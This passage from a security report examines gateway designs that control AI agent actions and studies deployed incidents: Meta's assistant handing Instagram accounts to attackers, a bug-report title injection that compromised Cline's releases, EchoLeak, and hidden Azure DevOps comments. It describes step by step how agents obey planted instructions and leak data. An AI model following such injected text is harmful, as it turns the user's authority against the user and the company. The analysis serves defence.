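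The third check is worded carefully because an earlier version let through the value "not a number", which programs use for the result of an impossible calculation. That version tested only whether the amount was above the limit, and "not a number" is neither above nor below anything. Mellafe Zuvic found the mistake with his own test set and corrected it.

The corrected version of ScopeGate blocked all of a fixed set of 48 attempts to get past it, including some that used misspelled tool names or invisible characters in account numbers. In a second test, another model tried 40 times to get around ScopeGate and was given the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorized calls. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten calls in a separate test of legitimate use.

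ScopeGate doesn't rely on the model to resist the attack. In a payment test, GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.5-Air and Latam-GPT (a model for Latin America) each attempted an unauthorized change of account in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt.

### What one author's tests can't show

Mellafe Zuvic wrote both ScopeGate and the tests, and he says that the results of 0 of 48 and 0 of 29 don't prove that nobody can get past it. The paired comparisons of crude and task-like attacks use only his own examples, one way of planting text, and single-turn conversations. He leaves timing attacks, longer campaigns, and attempts to corrupt the policy through other agents to later work.

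The test of legitimate use is too small to measure inconvenience well. Even if the ten calls were a random sample, ScopeGate could be refusing up to about 26% of legitimate calls, at 95% confidence. If a shop really did change its bank, ScopeGate would refuse the new account until somebody updated the list.

The results count only attacks that broke the policy, so they don't show what an attacker could do within it. For example, ScopeGate limits the amount of money in each call, but several smaller payments could still add up to a large loss. Counting orders, as ceLLMate does, would help, but the published checks don't include such a count. The tests also don't show how well ordinary developers would write the policies that all the results depend on.

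### Separating proposals from effects

ScopeGate is a *propose-commit* design, in which the model can only propose an action and a separate component decides whether to carry it out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes the basic version. The model chooses from a fixed set of actions, ordinary code allows or denies each proposal, and a trusted adapter carries out the allowed ones. If the code is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that the code denies. This guarantee follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it is still valuable because it holds for any model and any planted text.

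The timing of the check also matters, because a permission can expire before the agent acts. The owner might let her assistant share the camera feed until noon, and the assistant might propose this at 11:59 but not share the feed until 12:01. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) lets an agent prepare a proposal from old information, but requires a fresh check of everything the permission depends on before the proposal takes effect. CommitGate, the system in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), treats an early check as provisional and repeats it when the agent acts, while preventing the relevant records from changing.

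Other designs try to improve the evidence behind the decision. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), the agent is a courier that cannot carry out actions itself. It collects signed statements about one specific action and takes them to a hub, which checks the signatures and applies its policy. For example, the hub could require a department head's signed approval before allowing a refund, instead of relying on an email that mentions an approval.

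*Approve What, Exactly?* puts the gateway on a separate computer and requires that the agent be unable to produce or read the proof of the user's approval. A confirmation code emailed to the household owner would not meet this requirement, because the assistant reads her mail.

Extra checks don't help if they share the same weakness. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) points out that two interfaces may draw on the same underlying data, so a second reading can repeat an error in the first. A check is also limited to what the target system can express. In one of the paper's examples, the final check can confirm that a database change is compatible with the old version, but not that anybody approved it.

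### AgentKernel and the problem of hidden effects

A gateway works only if nothing else can produce the same effects. *AID-Guard* (2026) therefore requires somebody to list every credential, address, program and network connection that could produce a protected effect, and to update the list whenever one changes. Keeping the list current is manageable for one payment service but much harder for a computer on which an agent can install software.

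The request must also reveal everything that will happen. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states this condition as

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*)

Req(*a*) is the set of effects the gateway has verified for action *a*, and Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set *a* actually produces when the system is in state *S*. The hub's "run evening routine" command would break the condition because it would also open the door camera, an effect the gateway has not verified.

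Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, argue that checks inside an agent's own software can't meet such conditions. These checks are often optional, and they share a process with the agent they are supposed to control. They may inspect the values given to a tool without controlling other programs that the tool starts. The proposed solution is a mandatory layer between agents and the computer's ordinary operating system, with four parts:

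- **Identity** verifies who is acting and who authorized it, including when one agent passes work to another.
- **Perception** labels and filters outside content before the model reads it.
- **Cognition** keeps those labels on anything the agent remembers, so that a stranger's text doesn't later pass for a trusted fact.
- **Execution** compares the permission for a tool call with the requests that the running program makes to the operating system.

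Suppose a comment on a piece of software contains planted instructions, one agent summarises the comment, and another uses the summary to decide whether to release the software. A check on the final command alone would show only that the second agent has permission to release software. AgentKernel is meant to keep track of the comment's origin through the summary and the release decision.

Zou and colleagues also argue that a reliable boundary would let people give agents more freedom, with broader tools and less trustworthy inputs. This is plausible, and phones provide some evidence for it, since people can install unfamiliar apps partly because of the checks around them. But the paper contains a design, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, so it can't show how many useful tasks the checks would still allow. The execution layer also can't determine from a program's requests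 to the operating system why the user wanted the action, so it depends on the other three parts supplying the right labels and permissions.

### When the gateway becomes the deputy

A gateway needs authority of its own if it is to act on an agent's proposals. Many current products therefore keep passwords and access tokens in a *credential proxy*, which adds them to an agent's requests. ZenML, a company that makes software for running AI systems, gives an example with an internal wiki:

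1. The agent requests a page from the wiki. It doesn't have the wiki's token.
2. The request goes to the proxy.
3. The proxy recognises the wiki's address and attaches the token.
4. The wiki accepts the token and returns the page.

Keeping the token in the proxy protects it well, because a misled agent can't reveal a token it never had. But if a stranger's email caused the agent's request, the proxy uses its own access to fetch a page that the stranger chose but isn't allowed to read. If planted text counts as a request, the proxy is now the confused deputy under Gallo's refined definition.

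A better proxy would check more than the address. agentgateway (2026) describes a draft internet standard by Kenneth Hartman in which one component approves requests and another handles the credentials. This limits the damage if someone takes over the approving component, but that component still needs information about what led to the request. WorkOS, which sells login and access services, has its proxy's clients name the user they are acting for. The name helps only if the proxy can verify it, since an agent working for the lodger might otherwise name the owner.

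Combining many users and tools in one service gives attackers more openings. At the Black Hat security conference, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) described confused deputy attacks across agents, tools and users on platforms that manage access tokens for agents. Gateways are also attractive targets. According to SANS, a security training organisation, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, in March 2026 and stole passwords and keys, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

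A gateway should therefore have narrow permissions of its own and refuse requests that it can't connect to a user's task. The credentials should still stay with the gateway, because the agent would be easier to mislead and no better at keeping them secret.

Even a well-protected gateway can't always tell whether to allow an action. *Kairos* (2026) observes that a monitor can only estimate what influenced an action and can't know every intention in advance. If it must decide immediately, it will either refuse some legitimate work or allow some attacks. Kairos therefore holds back the effects it is unsure about. The agent can continue with a provisional result while a further check decides whether the monitor releases the effects or discards them and informs the agent. This allows time for a better decision, but the decision still depends on the quality of the further check.

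### A payment and a camera feed at the gate

Suppose the owner puts a gate like ScopeGate between her assistant and two tools, one that pays bills and one that shares the door camera's feed. Her policy might look like this:

| Check | Payment | Camera feed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | paying bills is allowed | sharing the feed is allowed |
| Authorization | the account belongs to her plumber or electricity company | the camera is the front door's and the recipient is her sister |
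| Money | at most $200 | not applicable |
| Idempotency | a key for this bill | a key for this request |

A stranger writes that the plumber has changed banks and is owed $150. The assistant believes it and proposes this call:

```
pay(account="stranger's account", amount=150)
```

The tool is in the policy, so the call passes the first check. It fails the second because the account isn't on the list. If the plumber really had changed banks, the gate would block the genuine payment too, and the owner would have to confirm the new account and update the policy herself.

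If the plumber sends a $150 bill for work he never did, the gate allows the payment because the account and amount are acceptable and the bill has a new key. To stop it, the gate would need evidence that he did the work, such as a signed statement from the owner.

The stranger's request for the camera fails in the same way as the false change of bank:

```
share_feed(camera="front door", recipient="stranger's address")
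```

As with a narrow capability, the email could still cause the assistant to share the feed with the sister at the wrong moment. The lodger could cause the same call just by asking, because ScopeGate's published checks apply the same lists to every user. The gate could apply a stricter policy to the lodger if it received a token that names both the user and the agent, as in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026).

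The payment is easier to control than the camera feed. All payments from the owner's account pass through her bank, so if the gate holds the only credential that the assistant can use there, the assistant cannot bypass it. A payment is also a single event, which the gate can delay until she confirms it. The gate covers only one of several routes to the camera, and sharing a feed continues after the call that starts it. The gate could approve ten minutes of video for her sister, but the hub or the camera would have to end the stream.

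## What incidents with deployed agents show

ScopeGate, CaMeL and most of the other defences have faced only attacks that researchers staged to test them. Failures in deployed products provide different evidence because they also involve forgotten credentials, shared storage and other details that no benchmark contains. Two of the five cases examined here were real attacks. Strangers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, and somebody published a tampered version of the programming tool Cline. The other three are researchers' demonstrations against Microsoft products.

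### Instagram accounts for the asking

In March 2026, Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The assistant could reset passwords, as 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method that circulated on Telegram. The attacker started a password reset for someone else's account, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the code let the attacker choose a new password. The attackers didn't have to plant instructions anywhere. Intruders used pro-Iranian images to deface the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

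In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the support tool "functioned as intended", but that a bug in separate code kept the system from properly checking that the address matched the one on the account. The deputy was therefore the recovery system as a whole. It used Meta's authority to reset passwords on behalf of people who had not logged in. They chose both the account and the address, much as Tymshare's user chose BILL.

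The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected and dates the breach to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it. The true number may be lower, because account owners may have requested some of the resets themselves. Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Two-factor authentication probably did protect accounts, since both Meta and the hackers who released the video said it worked, but The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that the attackers bypassed it.

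The Decoder also calls the case a prompt injection at its core, because a language model can't reliably distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. Willison (2026) thinks it hardly qualifies as one, and he has the better argument, because even perfectly separating instructions from data would not have shown whether the person in the chat owned the account.

Meta switched off the tool, cancelled the reset links it had produced and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again. It also promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, takeovers reportedly continued after Meta first announced a fix. The planned repair is to ordinary code, not the model, and Meta could make it centrally for all users, as DJI could for its vacuums.

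### From a bug report to a software release

Developers install Cline's command-line version from npm, a public library of software packages. In December 2025, Cline's makers gave Claude the job of sorting bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run shell commands. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, explains how a stranger could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials:

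1. The stranger puts instructions in the title of a bug report. Claude follows them and runs the stranger's code. The sorting job can read the project's code and write to its bug reports, but it cannot change the code.
2. The stranger's code replaces files in a cache, a store of reusable files that all the project's automated jobs share.
3. A nightly release job loads the replaced files and runs them.
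4. The release job has access to the publishing credentials, so the stranger's code can copy them.

This route contains two confused deputies. The first is a language model, and the second is the release job, which was ordinary software. The job looked up files by an expected name and ran them with its own authority, regardless of who had put them there. The compiler at Tymshare had a similar flaw in how it handled a file name. Khan (2026) adds in *Clinejection* that the credentials for nightly releases were as powerful as those for the main product.

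Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline's makers did not act until he published it on 9 February, and then they removed the sorting job within 30 minutes. Khan had tried the attack only on a copy of the project, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database. But *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that somebody else found Khan's test before he published the flaw and used it against Cline itself.

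While replacing the exposed credentials, Cline's makers deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, somebody used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Rizwan says nobody stole user data. The intruder could have used the same token to publish malware, so the damage was slight mainly because they chose a harmless addition.

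Rizwan compares Cline's original arrangement to "giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline's makers removed the AI sorting jobs and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. They also replaced the long-lived npm tokens with proof that a release comes from a particular job. Staff must now test that a revoked credential no longer works.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

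Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using company emails and documents. In 2025, the security firm Aim Security showed that a stranger could exploit this by emailing the employee, in an attack called EchoLeak. Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions to gather other data and encode it in a web request that the attacker could observe. The attack didn't require the employee to click on anything, and *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a working product. Copilot was the deputy, and it used its access to the company's data on behalf of the email's sender.

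*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither score measures harm that occurred, and they differ although both organizations described a leak that required no account and no action by the victim.

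A related demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature while it was connected to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email made the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. The request came from the research service's own servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser, and her employer could have missed it even if it inspected every connection from its own computers.

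### A public form in Copilot Studio

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. The flaw CVE-2026-21520 affected those that read forms filled in by outsiders. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security, which found the flaw, could use a form entry to make an agent send data to an attacker's server. The agent was the confused deputy because it used its access to company data for an outsider whom the company had invited to fill in a form.

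MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) describes the flaw in one sentence and classes it as command injection, a long-established category for programs that pass outsiders' text to something that executes it. Developers usually fix such flaws by neutralising the text, but David C argues that this has no complete equivalent for language models. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited the flaw and that an official fix existed.

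Claw Times dates the report to November 2025 and the patch to 15 January 2026. It also says the patch did not fully stop the data theft, but this is unconfirmed. The public descriptions don't establish which part of the route Microsoft closed. The researchers who found an earlier leak in Copilot Studio tested the repaired product and concluded that Microsoft had mainly added a filter for planted instructions, according to their account on the Cloud Security Alliance website. Adaptive attacks defeated most filters of this type in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

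Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Claw Times reports that Salesforce responded partly by requiring human confirmation by default for actions its agents take through email. This adds a check, but people often approve dangerous requests.

### A comment that only the agent could read

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where programmers store code and review each other's changes. Microsoft's MCP server for it lets an AI agent work there with the permissions of the person using the agent. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI* (2026) describes how Manifold Security demonstrated an attack:

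1. A contributor to one project proposes a change and hides a comment in its description. The web page doesn't display the comment, but the MCP server returns it to an agent.
2. A reviewer asks an agent to review the change.
3. The agent follows the hidden comment. It starts an automated job in another project and reads a confidential wiki page there.
4. The agent posts the page as a comment on the proposed change, where the contributor can read it.

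The reviewer's agent was the deputy. Every call it made was allowed, but it used the reviewer's permissions for a contributor who could not open the wiki page. The attack worked with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, but Manifold had set the agents to run tools without asking for approval. The attack also required a reviewer with wider access than the contributor, which Manifold considers normal because reviewers are often more senior. The Hacker News describes no real victims.

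Microsoft had already applied spotlighting, which marks outside text for the model, to wiki pages and build logs, but not to the descriptions of proposed changes, which were still unmarked on 21 July 2026. Marking them would make the defence consistent, but adaptive attacks usually get past spotlighting too. An access token limited to the project under review would be a stronger fix, because the agent could not open the other project however it interpreted the comment.

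### When a link supplies the user's request

More recent attacks on Copilot used links instead of documents. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes one in which text inside a web address became a prompt for Copilot's enterprise search. Copilot then searched with the victim's permissions, so a successful attack could expose anything the victim could access. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

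The security firm Varonis found a flaw in Copilot Personal and 365 Copilot that also relied on a crafted link. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), Copilot ran the attacker's prompt automatically, without the user's consent, and Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2026.

These attacks resemble cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page submits a form using the visitor's login. Many defences for agents, such as instruction hierarchies and provenance systems, usually trust the user's own request, but here the attacker writes the text that the agent receives as that request. Labelling text by its source would help only if the software recorded that this text came from a link. A simpler precaution would be to show the user the prompt and wait for her to submit it.

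### Which remedies would have worked

The table compares the five main cases with the remedies. "Depends" means that the remedy's setup would determine the result.

| Remedy | Instagram | Cline | EchoLeak | Copilot Studio | Azure DevOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway with per-call checks | yes | depends | depends | yes | depends |
| Capabilities | yes | yes | depends | yes | yes |
| Delegation records | no | depends | no | depends | no |
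| Provenance tracking | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| More resistant model | no | lower risk | lower risk | lower risk | lower risk |
| Reduced powers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

For Instagram, a gate that checked each call would have compared the new address with the account's record, as Meta's own code was supposed to do. In Copilot Studio, a list of permitted recipients would have excluded the attacker's server. In Azure DevOps, a gate that checked only the reviewer's general permissions would have allowed every call, so it would have needed a policy for that specific review. In the Cline incident, the gate would have received shell commands, which don't show that another job will later run the files they change. In EchoLeak, the gate would have had to cover the web requests that Copilot's service makes when it displays an answer, as well as tool calls.

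Even several checks together can leave a way to steal secrets. GitHub's Copilot agent had three layers of protection, including a network firewall. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that a researcher still got secrets out through an ordinary code upload, which the firewall allowed. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on LiteLLM gateways themselves, including credential theft.

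Narrow capabilities work well here because most of these agents had far more authority than their tasks required. Meta's assistant needed permission only to send reset links to the address on record. Claude needed only to label bug reports, and the Azure reviewer's agent needed access to only one project. An agent that reads a form could be allowed to store the entry but not to open other company data. Copilot is harder to restrict because an employee may ask it about almost anything. A capability system could still have stopped EchoLeak by withholding the authority to make outside requests, but only if displaying an answer also required that authority.

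Delegation records would not have helped in EchoLeak or the Azure case, because an employee was using the agent and the record would have named that employee. They don't suit Instagram's problem either, because people who need account recovery often can't log in. At Cline, a record could have named the stranger who filed the report, and software could have limited Claude to that stranger's permissions. The same is possible for someone who submits a form in Copilot Studio. But an agent with only a stranger's permissions might not be able to sort the reports or process the form.

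Provenance tracking suits the four cases with planted text. A policy could have prevented a bug report from determining a shell command, or a confidential page from reaching a contributor who wasn't allowed to read it. In the Instagram case, however, the new address came from the person using the assistant, and systems such as CaMeL trust that person. A stricter system could require the address to match the account's record, but that would be the same as the per-call check.

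A more resistant model might have refused to follow the planted text, and current models are better at this than those of 2025. Such resistance would have helped little at Instagram, where the request was routine for a support assistant and the fact needed to decide whether to grant it was in Meta's records.

Reducing the agents' powers would have stopped every attack, because an agent can't misuse a power it lacks. It is therefore more useful to compare what the companies gave up by doing so. Cline's makers gave up automatic sorting of bug reports, a small loss for a software company. Meta gave up a service for people locked out of their accounts, and Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* later reported that the company planned to extend it to more countries.

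All of these judgements are also made with hindsight. It is easier to write a policy against a known attack than against one nobody has tried, and an attacker who met any of these defences could have looked for another route.

### What case reports cannot show

Five cases can't show how often agents become confused deputies. Even the Instagram count can't be turned into a rate, because Meta's letter doesn't give the number of attempts or the number of genuine recovery requests during those six weeks. Failed attacks are mostly invisible because people rarely report that an agent ignored a planted instruction. The same limits apply to the 11 attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues classified.

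Some successful attacks may also go undetected. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks using EchoLeak, but it may not have been able to detect them all. ShadowLeak could have left no trace in the customer's own records. Instagram's users were more likely to notice an attack because they lost access to their accounts, but Meta still took about six weeks to discover the problem.

Collections of incidents can also lead readers to overstate harm if they count vulnerabilities found by researchers as attacks. The title of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) suggests actual thefts, but its summary describes vulnerabilities that researchers discovered. The Gemini calendar study could be miscounted in the same way, since the researchers attacked only their own accounts.

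Companies also decide which flaws to make public. In April 2026, Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed that planted text could make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak access tokens and API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to online services. All three companies paid rewards, but none issued a public security advisory or a CVE number, according to another Claw Times article, which cites The Register. Microsoft assigned CVE numbers to EchoLeak and the Copilot Studio flaw. It may therefore feature prominently in these cases partly because it is willing to publish flaws, and also because its products are popular and researchers are interested in testing them.
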